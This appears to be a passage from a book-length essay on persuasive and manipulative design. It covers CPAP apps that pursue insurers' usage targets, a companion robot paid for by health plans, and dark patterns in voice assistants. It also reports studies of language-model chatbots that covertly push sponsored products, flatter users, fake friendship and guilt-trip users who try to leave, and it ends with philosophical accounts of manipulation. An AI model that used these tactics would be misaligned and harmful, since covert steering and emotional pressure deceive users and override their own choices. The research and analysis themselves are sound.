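In 2018 ProPublica reported that Tony Schmidt, a Texan, had registered his new CPAP machine with its maker, ResMed, and opted out of further information. The morning after he first used it, he got an email that said, "Congratulations! You've earned yourself a badge!" He soon learned that data on his nightly use was also going to his equipment supplier and his health insurer. He sent the machine back and returned to an older model with a removable data card that he could take to his doctor.

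Another patient, the journalist Eric Umansky, had been using his machine for only about three hours a night because he needed a new mask. His supplier warned him that the insurer might not pay for one because he wasn't using the machine enough.

The rule behind such decisions is still in force. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, covers the machine provisionally for three months. To keep it, patients must use it for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period, according to *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), guidance from the Medicare contractor CGS Medicare, last reviewed in December 2025. After the trial period, a patient's own statement can be enough to document continued use. Many private insurers have copied the three-month test.

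The app for these machines, myAir, sets new patients almost exactly the same target. Resmed awards badges as patients work towards using the machine for four hours a night on 21 nights out of 30. A newer feature counts consecutive nights of at least four hours, with a "streak freeze" for people who miss one, according to Resmed's *myAir app updates*. Resmed also describes these targets on its Australian and British websites, although US Medicare doesn't pay for machines in those countries. Researchers also use four hours by convention, so the insurance rule may not be the only reason for the target.

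Resmed has published two very different figures for what the app achieves. Among patients whose clinicians monitored them remotely, 87% of those who used myAir met the Medicare standard, compared with 70% of those who didn't. That study looked back at existing records, and patients who install an app for their breathing machine are probably more motivated than the rest. Resmed also ran an A/B test, which gives comparable groups different versions of a product. Of 12,600 new patients with the app, half had goal tracking with its badges, and their compliance was 2.09% better. Even if that means percentage points, it is only about an eighth of the 17-point gap. The test covered only one of the app's features, but it is the one that combines praise with a target.

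Remote monitoring may add little by itself. *Effectiveness of remote monitoring in improving CPAP compliance* reports a randomised trial with 230 patients. After ten weeks, monitored patients used their CPAP machines for 6 hours 27 minutes a night, and the others for 6 hours 35 minutes. Both groups were already doing well, which left little room for improvement.

Patients today have a better chance of knowing where their data goes than Schmidt did, if they read the paperwork. Sleep Education's *Positive Airway Pressure and Your Privacy* says they must authorise the collection and use of their data when they get the machine, and that their insurer may see it. But the terms are scattered across documents, and Resmed's *Privacy Policy* (2025) refers patients to their health-care provider's privacy notice for medical data covered by US privacy law.

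A patient who refuses to share any usage data may have to buy the machine, which cost $400 to $800 in 2018, or go without a treatment that lets them stay awake while driving. That is much more pressure than a badge could exert, and a patient who agrees under it has not chosen the insurer's target the way a runner chooses a distance.

The insurer's goal only roughly matches the patient's health. Using the machine is good for patients, and paying for unused machines helps nobody, but the four-hour threshold is arbitrary. A patient who takes the mask off after four hours of an eight-hour night can earn the badge. Someone who manages three hours every night gets no badge and may lose the machine, although even two hours a night can bring some benefit.

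Dennis Hwang and colleagues tested the three-month rule on 132,492 patients of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, a health system that doesn't apply it. The Hospitalist's *CMS CPAP Rule Could Deny Coverage for Some Who Benefit Long Term* (2026) reports that about half would have failed it. Of those, 36% were still using their machines a year later, and about 14% averaged at least four hours a night. Poorer patients, women and people who were not white were more likely to fail.

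More explicit praise in the app could serve these patients better. "Two more nights of four hours and you will have met your insurer's test" would be more useful to an American patient than a badge, because it shows who set the goal and what is at stake.

### A companion robot that health plans pay for

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp with a head that swivels and lights up. It talks with older people who live alone, remembers details about them and starts conversations. It also offers virtual trips, bingo games, and reminders to take medicine and drink water (WAMC, *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*, 2023).

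Private customers pay $60 a month and a $250 enrolment fee for the ElliQ robot, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, but agencies in several states supply it free. Washington State now also pays for it through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports. Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, said that to win such customers the company had to change its pitch from the good ElliQ does for older people to "the good that it does for a health plan or a payer".

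Because of that change, ElliQ now estimates how well its owner is coping with everyday tasks, assesses their risk of falling, and can alert clinicians when the owner's condition seems to have changed. It also gets people to complete health assessments and short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, and helps health plans with their standard quality measures.

The published evidence of benefit is weak. In a Washington pilot, 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness, but only 43% said that the robot and its links to family and services made them feel safer, less lonely and less anxious. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reports a 95% reduction in loneliness itself in a New York pilot with more than 800 people. This would mean that loneliness had almost vanished. The state had not published its data on well-being at the time. Neither report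 mentions a comparison group, and people's belief that a programme has helped them is poor evidence that it did, as the drivers who received no feedback showed.

Owners seem able to decline ElliQ's suggestions without penalty. One owner told Fortune (2026) that he sometimes has to tell the robot to leave him alone for a while, though he appreciates that it remembers things about him. Giving up the robot is harder for someone who has little other company and could not afford the subscription themselves. Owners may also agree to a health check because they have grown fond of the robot, and the experiments on compliments suggest that this goodwill helps whoever is behind the request.

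It is less clear how much owners understand about the conversations. When ElliQ asks how someone has been feeling lately, the question may sound like small talk but be part of a screening questionnaire, and the answer may go to a clinician. Owners can agree to this only if someone has explained it to them, and one explanation on the day the robot arrives may not be enough for a person whose memory is failing.

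Skuler argues that everyone gains if ElliQ helps a person stay at home for another year, because the person keeps their independence and the state saves money. That is plausible for the many people who want to stay at home. But an agency's interests would diverge from theirs if it used the robot to justify sending a human carer less often. A health plan may also benefit as soon as its members complete the questionnaires, while a depressed member benefits only if somebody acts on the answers.

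## Dark patterns and advertisers' goals in home assistants

The health plans that pay for ElliQ save money when its owners stay well, so plans and owners can both benefit, whereas an advertiser can profit from a sale even if the buyer doesn't benefit. Advertisers pay for places on the speakers, televisions and kitchen screens in people's homes. Version C of the late-trip example, in which the car recommends a sponsor's café, is also paid advertising. Researchers call some designs that steer people towards a company's goals dark patterns, but payment alone doesn't make an advertisement a dark pattern.

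### From website tricks to a test

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, trace the term "dark pattern" to the designer Harry Brignull, who used it in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". One type, which he called a roach motel, makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. Another, confirmshaming, makes people feel guilty for saying no, for instance with a button that reads "No thanks, I don't care about saving money".

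Praise can pressure users in the same way as confirmshaming. If a message on a car's screen describes drivers who share their data as "responsible", it implies that those who refuse are irresponsible.

In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues collected 118 examples of dark patterns from their own use of products and from designers' blogs, social media and news sites, then sorted them into five strategies. The descriptions below draw on UXP2's *The dark side of UX Design*, and the spoken examples are invented.

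| Strategy | What the design does | How a spoken assistant could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Keeps interrupting the user's task | Offers a music subscription whenever someone sets a timer |
| Obstruction | Makes an action needlessly difficult | Takes a subscription by voice but accepts cancellations only on a website |
| Sneaking | Hides or delays relevant information | Mentions the delivery charge after placing the order |
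| Interface interference | Presents some options more favourably than others | Describes the sponsor's coffee at length and its rival in three words |
| Forced action | Demands a particular step before the user can continue | Won't play the radio until the user agrees to personalised advertising |

The table has no separate row for praise, but praise could count as interface interference if the assistant said "Great choice!" to people who picked the sponsor's coffee and "OK" to everyone else.

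Mathur and colleagues compared 19 definitions of dark patterns and found little agreement. Eight left out the designer's role, and ten included neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. The patterns themselves had more in common, since they changed either people's options or the information they received. But nudges do that too, so this doesn't distinguish dark patterns from nudges.

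*Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) defines a dark pattern as a design that benefits an online service by leading users into decisions "they might not otherwise make". Applying this definition means asking whose interest the design serves and whether the user would have chosen differently without it.

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices that serve the provider and that they would be unlikely to make if they knew the relevant facts and could refuse as easily as accept. These conditions matter because every nudge that works changes what people choose. Placing fruit at eye level, for example, leads some people to eat fruit they would otherwise have left.

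On this test, a car that suggests that a tired driver leave at 7 AM is nudging, since the driver gains and would probably agree on reflection. General Motors' Smart Driver fails the test if the allegations about it are right, because the company earned money from the data and many drivers would surely have refused if they had known insurers would see it. The sponsored café is harder to classify. The message is a useful tip for a driver who wanted coffee anyway, but a dark pattern for one who was misled into stopping because the car presented the café as a safety measure.

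A manufacturer could find out how many people fall into each group by telling a random half of its customers plainly that the café had paid, and counting how many still stopped. If far fewer stopped than in the other half, concealing the payment accounted for many of the stops.

### Steering without a screen

Most research on dark patterns concerns websites and apps, where people can scroll, compare prices and go back. A voice assistant reads options out one at a time, and listeners can't look back over them. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) cites research by Workflow Labs in which Amazon's shopping assistant cut a page of roughly 50 products to about five named recommendations. Some shortening is unavoidable in speech, because reading out 50 products at five seconds each would take more than four minutes.

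A listener can't see what the assistant left out, and has to remember the first price while hearing the third. A spoken label such as "sponsored" passes in a second and is easy to miss in a noisy kitchen, whereas on a screen it stays beside the product. Obstruction also becomes easier, because a company can design the assistant not to recognise unwelcome requests, such as cancelling.

*Understanding Dark Patterns in Home IoT Devices* (Kowalcyzk, Gunawan and colleagues, 2023) examined 57 devices for dark patterns in a laboratory set up to resemble a studio apartment. The devices included speakers, cameras, televisions, a Samsung refrigerator and a bathroom scale. The researchers worked through scripted tasks by voice, app and direct control, recorded about 20 hours of video, and marked every dark pattern they saw. They added 12 patterns that were missing from existing lists. One was the detour,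 in which a device unexpectedly sends the user elsewhere, such as to a website.

The researchers found an average of 10 or 11 different dark patterns per device, and between 3 and 90 instances. Preselected options and designs that made one choice more prominent were the most common. Speakers, doorbells and cameras had the most dark patterns, and Amazon and Google devices had more than those from other manufacturers.

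The longest sessions gave the researchers more chances to find dark patterns, and some speakers took over 45 minutes. Session length can't be the whole explanation, because most of the cameras took less than 20 minutes and still ranked among the worst. The counts also don't measure harm, since a pre-ticked box for a newsletter counts the same as one for sharing video. The devices date from 2017 to 2022, so the study predates assistants that run on language models.

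A voice can steer people by how it sounds as well as by what it says. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people listen to synthetic female Mandarin voices altered to sound authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant. The voices promoted a product in shopping tasks and a false answer in question-answering tasks.

An authoritative voice raised the share of people choosing the promoted option from 2.9% to 61.7% in shopping and from 22.7% to 77.3% in question-answering. Zhang and colleagues report these increases as 2,028% and 240%. Those figures differ mostly because the starting shares were different, since the rises were similar in percentage points, at 59 and 55.

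Friendly and emotional voices often worked best at moderate strength, and an exaggerated urgent voice could make people resist. Participants often didn't notice the influence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people hear speech as ordinary social contact rather than as a system's output, so they don't look for manipulation. The study was small and covered one language, and a household that hears the same assistant every day might get used to its tone. It also tested friendly tones but not compliments. Still, a manufacturer could evidently make praise more persuasive by changing only the voice.

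### Dark patterns in conversation

A language model can steer people without any buttons, and it can do so in sentences that no designer wrote. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke dark patterns. Three of the tested models also judged all the replies, and the one from Google was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Google's own models. On average, 48% of the conversations contained the pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke:

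| Category | What counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarised or rephrased | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Claiming to be a person or to have feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
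| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's beliefs | 13% |

The low figure for sycophancy doesn't measure flattery, because Kran and colleagues counted agreement under sycophancy and ingratiating behaviour under user retention, the second most common category. Brand bias is the category closest to an advertiser's goal, and it ranged from 1% for one of Mistral's models to 64% for GPT-4.

These rates don't apply to today's assistants, because the models tested are several generations old and the prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour, which ordinary users don't do. The tests also left out the hidden instructions a company gives a model inside its product, where a speaker's maker would put "mention our sponsor". Some categories would also fail the two-question test, since a model that garbles a summary may serve nobody's interest.

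In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) objected that benchmarks of this kind use one model to judge another and so can't show what people notice. They defined dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer people towards beliefs or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Gray and colleagues had assumed a designer who uses knowledge of human behaviour against the user. Shi and colleagues' definition doesn't require such a designer, so it can include unintended flattery.

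Researchers drew up five categories of dark patterns, with 11 subcategories, from earlier research and reported incidents, and wrote a scenario for each subcategory. For each scenario, 34 participants compared two replies to the same user, one with a dark pattern and one without. Participants said which reply they preferred, whether anything seemed wrong, how they felt about it and who they thought was responsible.

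Participants readily objected when a model broke strong social norms, for example by posing as an authority or starting sexual role-play. They also tended to spot commercial agendas, intrusive questions, overconfidence and unfounded agreement. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness or considered them normal for a chatbot, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some people who recognised a pattern liked it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or fun.

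With only 34 participants, the study is more useful for describing reactions than for measuring how common they are. The contrast between agreement and flattery is still useful, because people who want to know whether they are right have a reason to question a model that always agrees, while someone who hears "You've got great taste" after asking a speaker for a recipe has no such reason.

### Affection at the moment of leaving

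The closest experiment on using affection to keep users comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies tried to delay the departure, for instance by implying that it was too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The other five sold extras or subscriptions, and some carried advertising, so longer conversations could bring them more money.

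The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or carry on.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
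| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing it wants to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The declaration of need had the smallest effect, and a hint of withheld information worked much better. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the farewell, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

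De Freitas and colleagues did not test household devices. They contrast companion apps with "utilitarian" assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose conversations are more businesslike. People who ask for the weather, for example, rarely say goodbye. This contrast may be weakening, since Alexa+ users can now choose the assistant's personality and robots such as ElliQ are sold as companions. The finding most relevant to home assistants is probably that people feel they ought to answer a chatbot out of politeness. If they feel this after 15 minutes, they may feel the same about a friendly voice they have lived with for a year, including when it moves from a recipe to a special offer.

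### What advertisers can buy on Alexa+

Amazon offers advertisers a place in customers' conversations with Alexa. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) introduced a format for Echo Show devices, Amazon's speakers with screens, that lets customers make a purchase without leaving the ad. In its example, someone asks Alexa for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an ad for Papa Johns. Alexa suggests a large pepperoni pizza "for a relaxing night in", based on the person's favourite toppings from past conversations, and places the order.

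Papa Johns and Amazon both gain from the order, but a hungry person who likes pepperoni may well be glad of it. If the screen clearly marks the ad and the customer can just as easily ask for something else, the design is ordinary advertising. Amazon's example doesn't go further than this, but the design would become a dark pattern if Alexa presented the sponsor as its own best answer to "What should we eat?" without disclosing the payment. Adding "You've worked hard this week" would make it closely resemble the café message.

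Remembering the customer's toppings removes a question they would otherwise have to think about and makes a paid message sound like help from someone who knows the household. Amazon has used data from its speakers for advertising before. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) gave Echo speakers simulated owners with different interests and found that companies used the inferred interests to target ads on the web.

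Amazon's television assistant shows how much influence an assistant's first suggestion might have. On 19 August 2026 the company made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States. Customers can ask for "a top-rated thriller" and then narrow the results. According to Amazon, they now pick Alexa's top recommendation for search queries "over 40% more" than they did with the original Alexa.

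The 40% figure is a relative increase, and Rijo points out that Amazon gave no starting rate, period or method. It could mean that the share of searches ending with the top recommendation rose from 5% to 7%, or from 50% to 70%. Viewers would still ignore nearly every top recommendation in the first case, but the assistant would largely determine what they watch in the second.

Rijo takes "40% more" to mean that customers pick the top suggestion in a larger share of searches, which is the more natural reading. But it could also mean that they pick it 40% more times in total. Amazon also says that Alexa+ customers have nearly twice as many conversations on Fire TV as before. If the figure is a total and searches have doubled along with conversations, the share of searches that end with the top suggestion would have fallen by about 30%.

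Even a large rise in the rate could have an innocent cause. Amazon says the recommendations have improved, and people should follow better ones more often. People might also follow them more because a spoken list is harder to browse than a grid of pictures, or because a conversational assistant seems more trustworthy. Amazon could separate these explanations by putting a randomly chosen film first in a small share of searches. If people picked it almost as often as the best match, position would matter more than quality. The first place would then be very valuable to a film studio, although Amazon's announcement doesn't say that anyone can buy it.

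Retail Dive (2026) reports that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping, an assistant in Amazon's shop, spend 40% more per order than those who don't. But the assistant may not be the cause, because people may use it mainly when they are buying something expensive, just as the people who accept a subsidised watch may be those who already expect to exercise.

In 2025, Samsung began a trial of ads on the screens of some of its US refrigerators. Owners can recognise these as ads and look away, so the stronger objection is the lack of consent. Someone who bought a refrigerator without ads and received them later in a software update never had the chance to choose a different model. If turning the ads off also disabled a useful function, that would be what Gray and colleagues call forced action.

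A talking refrigerator that knew its contents would raise harder questions. It could say, "You've eaten so well this week, and your favourite yoghurt is on offer." That would combine a health coach's praise with a shop's goal of making a sale, and it would come from an appliance that the household uses to store food.

### Trials of sponsored recommendations

Researchers have tested whether people notice when a conversational assistant promotes a product, though so far in typed chats rather than on household devices. In an early experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants learned about two products from an AI shopping assistant that favoured one of them. About 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it. The steering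 still influenced the roughly 61% who noticed it, though less than it influenced the rest.

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot included advertisements in its answers. At least two-thirds of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those asked about a "sponsored" icon had not seen it.

The largest trial, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software chose one in five books at random to be "sponsored", so on average these were no better or worse than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, and anyone who noticed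 no promotion scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
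| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Picking at random would have produced about 20%. Telling the model to persuade therefore had a large effect, while moving from a search page to a chat made little difference. Only 22% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot thought it had favoured any product.

The labels barely helped, and the difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be due to chance. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't consider it when judging the chatbot's arguments. Labelling a product as a paid placement also doesn't disclose that the assistant has talked down the other products.

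Talking down the alternatives seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored book. Nearly every description of a sponsored book used glowing language, but the best predictors of success were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. Fitting the pitch to the reader also predicted success. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. The study measured praise of books, not of readers, so it can't show whether adding "You clearly have an eye for good writing" would have made the pitch more effective.

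After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The persuading chatbot therefore changed which book people chose without making them keener to have one. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower.

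A sponsor could be satisfied with that, because its own sales could rise even if total sales did not. Suppose 35 in every 100 shoppers keep their book, and sponsored books are as likely to be kept as others. For every 100 shoppers, sponsors would sell about 8 books through the search page and 21 through the persuading chatbot, while total sales stayed the same. Rival sellers would lose out, as would readers who would have preferred something else.

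People might resist more when buying a washing machine than when buying an e-book worth a few dollars. But real advertisers would choose whom to target, and a household assistant would have far more data about its users than this chatbot collected in one session. A spoken version might also be harder to resist, since listeners could not reread and compare the descriptions.

### Warnings that arrive in time

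A warning at the right moment might protect people even if labels don't. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that watches a conversation with a chatbot and barks when a separate language model detects a dark pattern. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. The chatbot was instructed to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 messages, and a decision followed each of those ten.

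One group of 30 had no help and followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7% of the decisions. People who saw warnings they could dismiss followed it in 53.7%. The clearest case was a choice between two real hotels, in which the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the unaided group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings.

More demanding help did no better. When people had to type a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed the steering 63.0% of the time. Two groups that learned about dark patterns beforehand followed it about 60% of the time. None of these three groups differed clearly from the unaided group, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

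The warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting the tricks. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged any of the ten. The dog also mistakenly warned the group that did best about four times per person when the script called for no dark pattern. Some of the effect may therefore have come from general wariness. The compliance figures cover only the steered decisions, so they can't show whether people also turned down good advice.

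The experiment comes very close to testing praise combined with a nudge. In two of the ten messages, the chatbot complimented the person's taste or instincts and then made a suggestion. People accepted 77% of these suggestions, the highest rate for any of the five patterns, and flagged only 4% of the messages. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that flattery can pass for normal conversation.

The study doesn't show that the compliment caused the compliance, because nobody received the same suggestion without one. A pleasant idea for a day in Paris is also easy to accept from anyone. The hotel choice, by contrast, offered a named alternative with its own price and ratings, and compliance was lowest for decisions of that kind, at 29%. To isolate the effect of praise, the researchers would have to make identical suggestions with and without the compliment, in random order.

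A home version of the dog would also face practical problems. On a laptop the warning appears beside the chat, but in a kitchen it would have to interrupt the assistant aloud, and households would soon tire of being wrongly interrupted several times a day. The dog would have to listen to everything the assistant said, too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that such a monitor should run on the user's own device and be open to independent checks, because a company could use the same tool to find out which people are easiest to steer.

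## Manipulation and the user's autonomy

People in the AI Watchdog trial accepted most of the suggestions that came with a compliment and hardly ever flagged them as suspicious. Some of those suggestions may have suited them well. There is an argument that flattering nudges wrong people even when the advice is good:

1. Flattery influences people by some route other than reasons.
2. Influencing people by such a route is manipulation.
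3. Manipulation wrongs people by undermining their autonomy, their capacity to govern their conduct by reasons and goals they accept as their own.

If all three premises are true, a flattering nudge wrongs anyone it influences. Philosophers have challenged each of them.

### Compliments and reasons

"You have been awake for 17 hours" is a reason to skip a late trip, because tired people drive badly. The compliment "You're one of our smoothest drivers" gives the driver no reason to stay home, since driving smoothly would, if anything, make the trip less risky.

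Praise can give people reasons to act. A runner who hears that they met their target every day this week learns that a harder target may be within reach, but only because the app would have told them something else after a bad week. Flattery carries no such information, so any influence it has must come mainly through the user's mood or their liking for the device.

Liking is a harder case, because wanting to please a friend is a good reason to help them move house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charming someone into wanting to please you among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation, though it says charm is hard to explain as a kind of trickery. The case is clearer with a car. A driver who stays at home to please the car is mistaken, because the car won't be pleased. The insurer might be pleased, but the driver may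 never have thought of doing the insurer a favour.

The first premise is therefore roughly right about flattery, though not about praise in general. It also applies only to the compliment, since the rest of the message may contain a good reason. Flattery doesn't always persuade, either. In Lee's trivia games, it made players less likely to follow the computer's suggestions.

### Four accounts of manipulation

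The second premise is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people dress up for job interviews, although one smart outfit is little evidence of what they are like from day to day. A graphic picture of a crash caused by texting may tell a driver nothing new. Both influence people without giving them much of a reason, yet it would be odd to call either manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several narrower accounts of manipulation, which differ on whether the car's message is manipulative.

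*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it, and the manipulator intends to hide it. Parading martinis in front of a friend who ought not to drink isn't manipulation, because the friend can see the temptation and fight it. But people who secretly arrange for that friend to come across articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating them, even though this leads to a decision the friend agrees is better.

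An influence can be hidden even when the message is visible. People who see a health warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warning to get smokers to drink instead, Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden. A driver who hears a safety tip similarly assumes that it is meant to keep them safe, which is false if an insurer or a café is behind the tip.

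Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, as the manipulator understands them. The ideals are that beliefs are true and relevant, that desires fit what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and that emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Moving someone towards these ideals is a kind of counselling, even if it works through feelings. A company that makes a driver proud of their caution because it thinks caution deserves pride is therefore not manipulating the driver, but it would be if it used that pride to make a gold badge seem more important than it thought the badge was.

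In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence someone manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect and deliberate. Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising an extreme case and an advertisement that links a slide projector with childhood memories a mild one. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" is a value judgement, so that if tricking a kidnapper is justified, the trick must have engaged the kidnapper's judgement sufficiently and can't be manipulation. But Sunstein had already explained in a footnote that the word concerns only the amount of reflection, so police officers can manipulate a kidnapper and be right to do so. It is still unclear how much reflection a four-second message must engage to avoid being manipulative.

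Sunstein's more recent description of manipulation is narrower. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his newer book, he describes it as trickery that prevents people from deliberating. An accurate compliment given openly might not count as manipulation under this description.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk asks why the influencer chose the method. On his account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, but don't care whether their method shows that person any reason for it. He first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because people took "careless" to mean lazy and many manipulators plan carefully.

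We can compare the accounts using the three versions of the late-trip message. Suppose the compliment is accurate, the driver doesn't know about the insurer or the sponsor because the maker prefers it that way, and the maker kept the compliment only because more drivers complied when they heard it.

| Account | Version A: driver's goal | Version B: insurer's goal | Version C: sponsor's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
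| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation, since the driver knows what the push is for | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | Not manipulation if the maker thinks it helps the driver weigh the trip properly | Depends on whether the insurer thinks the score should matter that much tonight | Manipulation, unless the maker sincerely thinks the driver should stop there |
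| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Slight, since the driver reflected when asking for help | Greater, since the message mentions neither risk nor price | Greater still, if "you've earned a rest" hides an advertisement |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

Klenk's account gives the most surprising result, because the message in version A is manipulation even though the driver asked for help and got it. It counts as manipulation because the maker would have kept the compliment whether or not it reminded the driver why they had wanted help. If the maker had chosen the wording to remind drivers of their reason, the message would not be manipulation on this account.

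Klenk accepts that, on this broad account, a great deal of selling is manipulation, as is much of what parents do with small children. He therefore treats the word as a description and leaves open whether a particular case is wrong. Anyone who adopts his account can easily defend the second premise, but can no longer assume that manipulation is wrong, which the third premise requires.

### Flattery that the user recognises

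Suppose the driver in version C knows that a sponsor is behind the compliment, enjoys it anyway and stops for coffee. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation. In their view, someone who recognises an influence can weigh it like any other fact, and if they give in, they have simply acted on a bad reason. They judge Uber messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!", which encourage drivers to keep working, in a similar way. The messages exploit people's attachment to goals, but drivers can see what Uber is doing. The verdict might change if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver's bills were due.

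Noggle disagrees, because people can know that somebody is playing on their emotions and still give in. Klenk's example is Zaire, who works in online marketing and starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also argues that defining manipulation as hidden influence wrongly makes it depend on the target rather than the manipulator. Under this definition, a salesman whose trick is noticed has not manipulated anyone, although he acted just as he would have with a less observant customer. Governments might then conclude that they should train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the companies that use them. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection. They accept that manipulation has to succeed, but for practical purposes they examine "manipulative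 practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They can therefore criticise a company even if some customers notice its tricks.

The experiments on flattery suggest that this dispute relies on too simple an idea of recognition. Chan and Sengupta's participants discounted a store's flattery but still liked the store for it. They may have recognised the flattery without noticing its remaining effect on them. So even if manipulation requires hidden influence, some recognised flattery could count as manipulation, provided that the flatterer was relying on that effect.

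### A system trained only on responses

A device may flatter its user without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose a car's software tries thousands of messages, records which ones drivers obey, and sends more of those. If drivers obey flattering messages more often, the software will flatter them more, even though its designers never mentioned flattery.

Noggle's account doesn't easily cover this case, because nobody intended to lead the driver astray. The account of Susser and colleagues has a similar problem if nobody meant to hide anything. Sunstein's definition fits better, because it can be applied to the message itself. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests looking for influence that is not accidental, which can include influence by recommender systems and generative AI whether or not they have intentions. The flattery here is not accidental,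 because the software sends it more often when flattery works.

On Klenk's account, the important fact is that the software selects messages only by their effect, regardless of whether they show the driver a reason. If the company chose this method and didn't care what it would find, it is manipulating its customers. Whether the software is also a manipulator depends on whether a machine can aim at or disregard anything. That question is harder, and it matters less for deciding who should fix the problem.

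Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them could not understand causes. That argument is weaker now that language models can explain at length why tired people crash. But the ability to give reasons doesn't show that a system aims to reveal them. A system trained only on compliance learns to give a good explanation only if it gets more drivers to stay at home than a compliment does.

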